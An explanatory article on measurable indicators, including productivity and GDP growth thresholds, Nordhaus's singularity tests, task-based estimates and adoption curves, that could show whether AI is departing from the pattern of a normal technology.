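# Indicators that would show whether AI is departing from the pattern of a normal technology

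## What would it mean for AI to stop behaving like a normal technology?

Most people who study the prospects of AI expect it to have large effects, but they differ on timing. Some regard AI as a normal technology, which may be transformative but whose effects arrive only as fast as people and institutions adopt it, typically over decades. Others expect a discontinuous transition, in which the pace of progress or impact breaks sharply from its earlier trend within a few years. Researchers on both sides have therefore looked for indicators, which are quantities that people can measure before the outcome is obvious and that would probably differ between the two futures. Candidates include economic growth, the spread of AI use, the work AI systems do unaided, the authority people give them, the money AI companies earn and invest, and the speed of AI research.

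### Two expectations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named the first view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their term "normal" covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet. It means that AI remains a tool under human control and that its effects depend on slow processes outside the technology itself. Engineers have to turn a model into a reliable product, people have to learn to use it, and firms, courts and regulators have to change their habits. A better model removes few of these obstacles, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades even if capabilities keep improving quickly. OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, and some of them became more sympathetic to the essay. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*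 (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) responded that a weak release is not evidence for their view, just as a breakthrough would not be evidence against it.

Two weeks before the essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, had set out the opposite expectation as a story about a fictional AI company. They predict that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, and the engine of their story is AI research itself. The company trains models that are good at programming and at running experiments, uses them to build better models sooner, and gives those models the next round of work. For 2025 and 2026 the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores as straight lines. Beyond that point they bent the lines upward, because they expected AI to be doing enough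 of the research by then to change its speed. (2027 was their likeliest single year for human-level AI, with median dates somewhat later.)

In November 2025, members of both groups wrote a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They all expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical ones. The two groups mostly agree on how large the eventual effect will be, but they disagree on how fast it will come because they disagree about what mainly holds AI back. Systems that improve AI can remove the obstacle if it is the ability of the systems themselves, but mostly can't if it is the world around them.

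Steve Newman (2025), in *Lab vs. Life*, illustrates the difference by comparing AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with Waymo's driverless cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in history after three hours of practice against itself. Waymo's cars have taken about twenty years to develop, because engineers had to test each stage on real streets and learn from what went wrong. Whether AI stops behaving like a normal technology depends largely on whether AI research, and the valuable work beyond it, is more like chess or more like driving. Writing code and running experiments on computers looks closer to chess, which is why *AI 2027* starts there, while much of the rest of the economy looks closer to driving.

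### Where normality would end

The two groups agree on a boundary, which is strong AGI (artificial general intelligence). The Asterisk essay defines it as something like "humans in the cloud": AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and adapting to new work, faster and more cheaply. Both groups treat AI before that point as a normal technology. When it automates one part of a research project, another part becomes the bottleneck, so the whole project speeds up only moderately. Strong AGI would not be limited in this way, since it could move to the new bottleneck as readily as a person could. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. They doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because they think general ability depends on a system and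 its surroundings together, and that a developer can reach it only through long contact with the real world. The *AI 2027* group adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI arrives.

Strong AGI works well as a boundary but is nearly useless as an indicator, because anyone who could confirm that it existed would already be living through the transition. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would reliably recognize AGI even afterwards.

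Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the development of more capable AI systems, is the usual explanation of how AI might suddenly stop behaving like a normal technology. Authors differ on how strong the effect must be to count. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fade. An AI company that writes its training code with an AI assistant already meets this definition, so an announcement that self-improvement has begun is weak evidence of a departure from normal technology. The important question is how strong the effect is. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect it to produce an explosion of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, to limit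 it, though they concede that their view is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In a July conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

### From invention to reorganized work

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through use, including the reorganization of work that makes it productive. In slides for a World Bank conference, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages and pairs each with a kind of measurement.

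| Stage | Example | Measurement | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation: products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
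| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Organizations, laws and norms must change |

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. It is cheap and quick to run, but it measures what a model can do under test conditions, which may differ from those of a job. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but legal work differs from answering exam questions. Uplift studies come closer to real work. Researchers give an AI tool to some people and withhold it from others, then compare the results. Uplift is the factor by which the tool speeds up the work, so 2x means the same work takes half the time. Surveys measure who uses AI in practice, how often and for what. If this use has large enough effects, they should eventually appear in economic indicators such as output per hour of labor.

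Indicators from neighboring stages can point in different directions. Narayanan cites a survey finding from August 2024 that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which implied a gain in labor productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. People could accurately quote the first figure to argue for a revolution or the last to argue for business as usual. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point when they answer claims of record-breaking adoption with the slogan "deployment is not diffusion". A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but few of them may use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on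 any given day.

The final stage is usually the slowest. Narayanan compares it to the electrification of factories, which brought large gains only after owners had rebuilt their plants and routines around electric motors. On the normal-technology view, most of AI's economic effect will come only after similar changes, which AI labs cannot make for their customers.

AI could also depart from the normal pattern at one end of the chain and not the other. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which achieved capabilities change the economy. If takeoff were fast and diffusion slow, laboratories would make rapid progress while national statistics looked ordinary. In the reverse case, even modest models would cause upheaval at work. Anyone claiming that AI has stopped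 being normal therefore needs to specify the stage. The first combination could persist for some time without weakening Narayanan and Kapoor's position much, because their prediction concerns impact.

### Level, growth and acceleration

A very large or fast-growing number is not enough for a break, although people often call AI explosive when they mean one or the other. The three invented series below show how a break differs from both.

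| Year | High level, slow growth | Fast, steady growth | Rising growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,010 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,020 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,030 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 1,040 | 16 | 120 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 32 | 720 |

The high-level series is the largest in every row but barely changes. The steady series doubles each year. Its yearly additions grow from 1 to 16, so its line gets steeper on an ordinary graph, but its growth rate stays at 100%. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the line is straight, and the first three values would have been enough to predict the rest. In the last column, the multiplier itself rises from 2 to 3 to 4 and so on, so the line curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. A year after the table ends, that column would reach 5,040, well past the series that began a thousand times larger. In year 1, though, it is identical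 to steady doubling, and in year 2 the gap between 4 and 6 is small enough for noisy measurements to hide.

Ord states the distinction as an equation. Let *A* be the capability of AI and *dA/dt* the speed at which it improves. If *dA/dt* = *kA*, with *k* a constant, improvement is proportional to the level already reached and growth is exponential, like the steady doubling above. Economists generalize this to *dA/dt* = *kAʳ*. When *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of capability more than doubles the speed of improvement, and capability would become infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord adds a case between exponential growth and a singularity. If *dA/dt* = *A* log *A*, growth outpaces every exponential but never reaches a singularity. Ord also expects any real process to meet some limit before reaching infinity,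 so a rising growth rate can be a real break from the normal pattern and still end in a plateau.

Steady exponential growth, by contrast, is common among normal technologies. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, yet computers still took a generation to have their full effect on offices. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes a "forecastability test" on this basis, under which AI stays in the normal regime as long as simple scaling trends predict its performance. The test is a sensible way to check whether capabilities have already broken from trend, but it is a weaker guide to what comes next. *AI 2027* also drew straight lines through 2026, and a steady trend can continue until AI gains an ability that changes the trend.

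In an intermediate case, growth jumps once from one steady rate to a faster one, as in 1, 2, 4, 16, 64. *AI 2027* measures such changes with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. If the multiplier rises to 1.5 and stays there, progress is faster but steady. For the growth rate to keep rising, the multiplier has to keep rising too, or something else has to keep speeding up progress.

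### What makes an indicator useful

A leading indicator moves before the change of interest, and a lagging one moves only after it. Whether an indicator leads or lags therefore depends on the change being tracked. If the concern is mass unemployment, a jump in the speed of AI research would be a leading indicator and national output a lagging one. But for someone worried about what happens inside the laboratories, faster research is itself the change of interest, and most public statistics lag it.

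A useful indicator is measurable, changes early enough for people to act, and is more likely to change in one future than in the other. National output does well on the first and third criteria, since statisticians already compile it and world growth of 30% a year would settle the question, but by then there might be little left to prepare for. Benchmark scores are easy to measure and change early, but both sides in the Asterisk essay expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so high scores do little to show which side is right.

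To illustrate the last condition, suppose an observer gives some result a 90% chance in either future. Seeing it should not change the observer's odds of a discontinuous transition. If another result has a 40% chance on the path to a transition and a 4% chance on the normal path, seeing it should multiply those odds by ten. Statisticians call that factor the likelihood ratio. An impressive event can have a ratio close to 1, as much of what makes news about AI probably does.

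Newman (2025), in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, described the slowest and fastest futures that seemed defensible and looked for where they diverged. In the fast one, AI agents spread beyond early adopters and handle longer and messier jobs, spending on data centers keeps growing geometrically, and there is at least one breakthrough in technique each year. Newman thought the most important difference was how much AI speeds up AI research. That indicator is early and distinguishes well between the two futures, but Newman doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could see it.

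Because the best evidence is so hard to reach, Narayanan has argued against settling the question with any one number. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, pressed him for observations that would separate their two worldviews. Narayanan preferred to gather a collection of indicators for each worldview and use human judgment to decide which fits better, rather than rely on the narrow yes-or-no questions that forecasters like because they are easy to score. The drawback is that two people can judge the same collection differently, unless they have written down beforehand what they expected to see.

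## How fast would productivity or GDP have to grow to signal a break?

A technology that transforms the economy should eventually make it grow faster. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, is the broadest measure of that growth, but it also rises when more people go to work. Economists looking for a technology's effect therefore usually study productivity, which they measure in two ways.

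Labor productivity is output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the official American figures, which come from dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is stricter, because it leaves out growth that comes from extra equipment as well as extra labor:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labor's share × growth in hours)

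Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, and owners of capital receive 40% of income. Capital then accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the growth and labor for 0.6, which leaves total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 0.8%. Labor productivity grows by about 2%. The difference matters for AI because a company can raise its output per hour by installing new chips, without having found a better way to use them.

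### From a good decade to an explosion

The lowest threshold is the fastest productivity growth the United States has sustained before. Output per hour has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since 1947, and by about 3% a year in the strongest decades, including the one that began in the mid-1990s, when companies were learning to use computers and the internet. A return to 3% would make AI comparable to other successful normal technologies.

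A decade of 4% or 5% GDP growth would exceed anything in the postwar record, but some economists expect roughly that if AI goes well. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI, yet they treat 4–5% growth as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and rates above 10% as extremely unlikely. They suggest first asking how much richer people will be, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich in that time takes 16.6%, a rate that would make people a hundred times as rich in 30 years.

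Moll has also bet on this. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so they would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20%. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, by the Yale economist Nordhaus (2017), set a slightly higher threshold of 20% economic growth a year.

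The highest of the common thresholds is explosive growth, which *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. That rate is ten times the average since 1900. Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders used the same number in a bet on whether world output or energy use will exceed 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043. The *Explosive Growth Bet* page reproduces the terms.

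A growth rate *g* doubles the economy in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which gives the following times.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | What the rate corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 47 years | US labor productivity, 2007–2019 |
| 2.2% | 31 to 32 years | US labor productivity since 1947 |
| 3% | 23 years | Best postwar decades for US productivity; world output since 1900 |
| 5% | 14 years | Faster than any of those decades; top of Moll and Imas's baseline |
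| 15% | 5 years | The 2033 bet |
| 20% | 3.8 years | Nordhaus's singularity |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson's explosive growth |

A growth rate means little without a period and a starting point. Economies often grow quickly for a year after a recession, which is why both bets measure growth from the previous peak. Poor countries have sustained rates near 10% by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, so the thresholds apply to the world or to a country at the technological frontier, such as the United States.

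### Nordhaus's tests

Growth of 20% a year would be obvious without careful statistics. Nordhaus wanted to know whether smaller changes would show up first. The final version of his paper, Nordhaus (2021), published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*, bases its tests on a simple model in which the economy uses two inputs, labor and information capital (computers and software). In the model, information capital improves rapidly while labor does not.

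What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily firms replace one input with another when relative costs change. If it is below 1, a shortage of workers limits the gains from cheap computing. Information capital then earns a shrinking share of income, and economic growth slows toward the growth rate of labor. If it is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production. Growth keeps accelerating because the economy can produce information capital but cannot produce workers in the same way. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth exceeded the range of the chart after about 70 years. It reached 20% a year around when capital's share of income passed 80%.

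Nordhaus derived six tests from this reasoning and applied them to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now reruns three of them monthly, along with several new ones. The right-hand column shows its grades as of July 2026.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes readily for labor | Ambiguous: elasticity close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
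| Productivity growth accelerates | Negative | Kept: neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about a century from 80% | Kept: strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped: the ratio might fall instead |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, but over a century away | Kept as three series: one strong, two mild |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

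Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would not reach 80% until around 2100. This estimate assumes a steady trend, but the hypothesis being tested is that growth changes abruptly once AI crosses some boundary. Slow movement before the boundary is consistent with both an abrupt change and continued gradual growth. The tests would therefore give early warning of a gradual takeover by information capital, but much less warning of a sudden one.

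The Stanford lab grades two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and it sees no decisive evidence overall. It grades each indicator by fitting a trend to data up to 2019, simulating what would have happened if that trend had gone flat in 2010, and checking where the latest reading falls. A reading in the top 5% of simulations counts as strong. An indicator that was already rising before 2010 can therefore earn a strong grade just by continuing to rise. The lab's notes describe both of its strong indicators, capital's share (the counterpart of labor's share) and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing historical upward trends, which began long before ChatGPT. The three growth indicators (output, labor productivity and TFP) are all neutral.

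One of the lab's additions, real interest rates, could give earlier warning. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher real rates before any extra growth arrives. Real rates on ten-year government bonds are somewhat elevated, which the lab counts as mild evidence, though many other things move interest rates.

### Adding up the tasks

Other economists start with the work AI can do and calculate how much growth it should produce. Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the best-known estimate, which multiplies four inputs to get the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs beside those of later papers.

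Acemoglu assumes that tasks exposed to AI account for 20% of GDP, or $200 of every $1,000. Companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks, worth $46. Labor receives 53.5% of that value, about $25, and AI saves 27% of the labor cost. The saving is about $6.60 per $1,000 of GDP, or 0.66%. Spread over a decade, that adds 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, which is too little to detect in national statistics.

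Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put larger numbers into the same formula and get a result ten times as big. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses a similar formula for three scenarios running to 2030.

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share automated | Cost saving | Labor share | TFP gain | Points per year |
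|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.68 |
| Korinek, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years | 0.12 |
| Korinek, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51 |
| Korinek, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.10 |

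(Korinek and colleagues state cost savings as logarithms; 0.80 means that the cost of a task falls by 55%.)

Aghion and Bunel differ from Acemoglu by no more than a factor of three on any single input, but their estimates differ tenfold because several of these differences multiply together. Evidence on any one input, such as how many exposed tasks are worth automating, would narrow the range considerably and should arrive sooner than a clear change in national productivity.

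The formula has a ceiling. If every task in the economy were exposed to AI, companies automated all of them, and AI did the work for free, the formula would give a gain of 57% using Aghion and Bunel's labor share, or about 4.6% a year for a decade. The formula is an approximation for modest changes and wasn't meant for so extreme a case. It can't settle the argument over explosive growth because it counts a one-time saving on existing tasks and leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention.

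That omitted effect is central to the case for explosive growth. Davidson observes that world growth has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years and attributes this to a feedback loop. For most of that time, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could replace workers, including researchers, might restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into extra AI much faster than into extra people.

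### Why tasks that resist automation hold growth down

The things AI cannot do may limit that loop. In an economy that spends half its income on goods AI can produce, with productivity growing by 20% a year for those goods and 1% for the rest, average growth starts at 10.5%. But the automated goods keep getting cheaper, and people want only so much of them, so a growing share of spending goes to everything else. Once automated goods make up only a tenth of spending, average growth is down to 2.9%, even though AI is improving as fast as before.

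Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services such as live music grow relatively expensive. Nordhaus looked for it in American spending on 89 categories of goods and services since 1929, and found that the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The effect would be larger if AI made productivity differ much more between industries.

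Moll and Imas base their case against double-digit growth on this and related obstacles. They accept that a textbook model produces explosive growth once machines can replace labor throughout the economy. But they think this result requires five conditions to hold at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued heavy spending on what AI automates, enough buyers and investors, no ruinous AI-driven cyberattacks, and explosive technological progress as AI automates research. Physical inputs, messy jobs and services that people want from other people could each prevent the second.

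The bottleneck argument is much weaker if nothing essential resists automation. In Nordhaus's example, going from two pilots to one doubles an aircraft's output per pilot, but going from one to none raises it without limit. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, leaves open how severe physical bottlenecks would be, how strictly governments would regulate, and how quickly automation could proceed. Much of the disagreement over growth is therefore about whether AI will do nearly all tasks or every essential one, and past growth rates are little evidence either way.

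Forecasts for fast AI progress vary widely. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that American GDP in 2030 would be 1.6% larger than without AI in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, 8.3% larger in the substantial one and 32% larger in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work. The 32% gain averages less than 5% extra growth a year over six years, but it is heavily concentrated at the end, when growth reaches 15% a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that around 10% of the 10,980 members of the public it surveyed about AI's future gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

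People who build AI often expect faster growth than economists do. Moll and Imas cite figures of 10–15% a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 30% or more from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has already changed most of the work.

### The productivity J-curve

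Even a large effect of AI on productivity could be missing from the statistics at first. A company that adopts a major technology has to retrain its staff, redesign its procedures and often write new software. Much of this work is an investment, but statisticians do not record it as output, so productivity seems to stagnate or fall in the meantime. Later, when the investment starts to raise output, measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity. This pattern is called the productivity J-curve because the dip and recovery look like the letter J on a graph.

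A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units. It assigns ten of them to reorganizing production around AI, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are creating something valuable. When they return, the new system lets the 100 workers produce 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, but 10 of the 25 extra units only return output to its original level.

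The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the idea, argued in early 2026 that the United States was leaving the dip. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and described the change as a move from an investment phase to a "harvest phase" (Fortune, 2026). A revision had just cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output seemed to be growing well. The evidence on output has since weakened. Trackers at the time put fourth-quarter growth at 3.7%, but a chart published in November in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows it at 0.2%.

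Others doubt that AI caused the pickup. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on national productivity is still small and that the recent improvement probably has causes older than generative AI. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that productivity rose from 2022 to 2025 because hours worked fell, whereas output growth led the 1990s gains from the first year.

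The J-curve is a plausible account of how companies absorb technology, and it fits well with the normal-technology view of slow adaptation. But it makes weak productivity data ambiguous, because gains could be on their way or there could be none coming. Only separate measurements of the hidden investment could show which.

### The latest American figures

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year; in those three months it grew by just over 1%. Investment, some of it in AI data centers, contributed to the rise, as did consumer and government spending.

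Labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, its fastest since 2020. Hours were flat and output rose, so falling hours do not explain the growth. Over the full year productivity rose by 2.4%, revised up from the figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

None of these numbers reaches even the lowest threshold for long enough to count. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost exactly the average since 1947. Whether this looks like a revival therefore depends on the period used for comparison.

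### How long it takes to see a one-point rise

If AI raised trend productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.5% a year, the increase would be large by historical standards and about fifteen times Acemoglu's estimate. It could still take years to detect because quarterly figures vary so much.

Recent data can be used to estimate how much growth varies from quarter to quarter. GDP growth was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, then 2.2% and 4.3% in the second and third quarters of 2026. The standard deviation of these five readings, a measure of their typical distance from the average, is 2.0 percentage points. Productivity is also volatile, according to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026). It grew at 2.1% and 4.9% in the last two quarters. Productivity growth of 2.4% over the year implies that the two quarters before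 averaged about 1.3%, which puts the standard deviation of the four at 1.7 points or more. Two points is therefore a fair estimate of the standard deviation in calm times, though three is safer for a period that includes a recession.

Averaging over *n* quarters divides the noise by the square root of *n*. By the usual statistical standard, a rise is detectable when it is at least 1.96 times as large as the remaining noise. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a one-point rise reaches that threshold after (1.96 × 2)² ≈ 15.4 quarters, or 16 in practice. Even then, chance variation would keep the measured rise below the threshold half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires a multiplier of 2.8, which doubles the wait to 32 quarters.

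| True rise in annual growth | Even chance of detection, noise of 2 points | 80% chance, noise of 2 points | 80% chance, noise of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 quarters | 32 quarters | 71 quarters |
| 2 points | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 18 quarters |
| 3 points | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
| 5 points | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters |

These rough numbers are based on the assumption that each quarter's noise is independent, and they would be lower if an overestimate in one quarter tended to reverse in the next. They are also based on the assumptions that the old trend is known exactly and that later revisions don't matter, although the latest revision to quarterly productivity growth was 1.3 points, larger than the rise in question.

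In the 27 quarters since 2019, productivity growth has averaged 0.8 points more than in the 48 before them. By the same arithmetic, with noise of 2 points and uncertainty in both averages, that difference is about 1.7 times the noise left after averaging, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The pandemic made the actual noise larger than 2 points. Only 15 full quarters passed between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of September 2026, so an AI-driven rise of one point could have lasted that whole time without our being able to confirm it from the productivity figures. Growth of 15% or 30% a year, on the other hand, would stand out within a quarter or two.

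## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies did?

People have to use a technology before it can raise output, so adoption should move earlier than the productivity statistics. It usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few enthusiasts start, use climbs quickly as others copy them, and growth slows once most of the people who want the technology have it. The standard formula for this is the logistic curve:

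*A*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*A* is the share of people using the technology at time *t*, and *L* is the ceiling that this share approaches. The share reaches half the ceiling at time *t*₀, and *k* sets how steeply it climbs. Early on, the curve is almost exactly exponential.

For example, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* that 44.6% of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose everyone will eventually use it, so that *L* is 100%. The ratio of users to non-users doubled in those 1.75 years, from 0.81 to 1.62. On a logistic curve this ratio grows exponentially at rate *k*, so *k* = ln 2 / 1.75, or about 0.40 a year. Use would then have passed 50% in early 2025 and would reach 90% in the second half of 2030.

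If a quarter of adults never take it up, *L* is 75%, and the same two readings give a *k* of about 0.66. Between those readings the two curves never differ by much more than one percentage point, so the data cannot yet show where adoption will level off. This uncertainty also makes it hard to test for a break from the curve. On a single S-curve *k* stays constant, so a rise would mean adoption was accelerating beyond its usual course. With a ceiling of 100%, *k* stayed steady, at 0.39 in the first nine months and 0.41 in the following year. With a ceiling of 75%, it rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

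### The comparison with computers and the internet

Generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Its chart counts from 1981 for computers, when IBM released its PC, from 1995 for the internet and from 2022 for generative AI. Computers took 22 years to reach 69% of American adults. On either of the logistic curves above, generative AI would reach that level in 2027, less than five years after the release of ChatGPT.

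The 53% figure covers American adults, not the whole world, and matches the 2025 average of Bick and colleagues' estimates. The same chapter of the AI Index cites Microsoft data that put US adoption at 28.3%, 24th in the world. The chart's comparison with the internet also slightly favors AI, because its figures for the internet's early years include people of all ages, while the AI survey leaves out children and anyone over 64. This difference probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

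OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. According to Tech.eu, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, so its audience grew about eightfold in two years and by no more than half in the next year. PPC Land reported in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Many people use both products, so the companies' totals overlap. The totals also count someone who asks a single question the same as someone who works with the model all day.

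Narayanan and Kapoor accept that access to generative AI has spread quickly. But in *AI as Normal Technology* they objected that comparisons with the PC ignore how many hours people use each technology and how much more a PC cost. Anyone who already has a phone can try a chatbot for free. They thought generative AI might even have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by intensity of use.

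Near-universal use of AI would not count against their view either. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan predicts that generative AI will mediate most knowledge work, as the internet already does. He notes that the internet took a few decades to reach that point and had only small effects on productivity. The dispute is therefore mainly about how deeply people use AI.

### From any use to reorganized work

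"Adoption" can mean having used AI at all, using it regularly, spending many working hours with it, or reorganizing work around it. The table gives a recent US figure for each, along with the Census Bureau's count of businesses that use AI.

| Kind of adoption | What the survey measured | Who answered | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | "Do you use Generative AI?", at work or elsewhere | Adults aged 18–64 | 61.8%, Q2 2026 |
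| Any use at work | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | Employed adults aged 18–64 | 45.2%, Q2 2026 |
| Regular use | Used generative AI for work in the past week | Employed adults aged 18–64 | 39.2%, Q2 2026 |
| Daily use | Used AI at work every day | 23,717 employees | 13%, February 2026 |
| Hours of use | Share of all work hours assisted by generative AI | Employed adults aged 18–64 | 6.3%, Q2 2026 |
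| Use by businesses | Used AI "in any of its business functions" in the past two weeks | Employer businesses | 25.0%, November 1, 2026 |
| Reorganized work | Built new workflows in order to use AI | Businesses using AI | 15%, winter 2025–26 |

Most of the worker figures come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly online survey, including their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The daily-use figure comes from a Gallup poll described in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Half of the employees in that poll used AI at work, whether daily or less often. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) shows a similar drop from any use to regular use, since 30% of the workers who said they used AI for their jobs had not used it in the past week.

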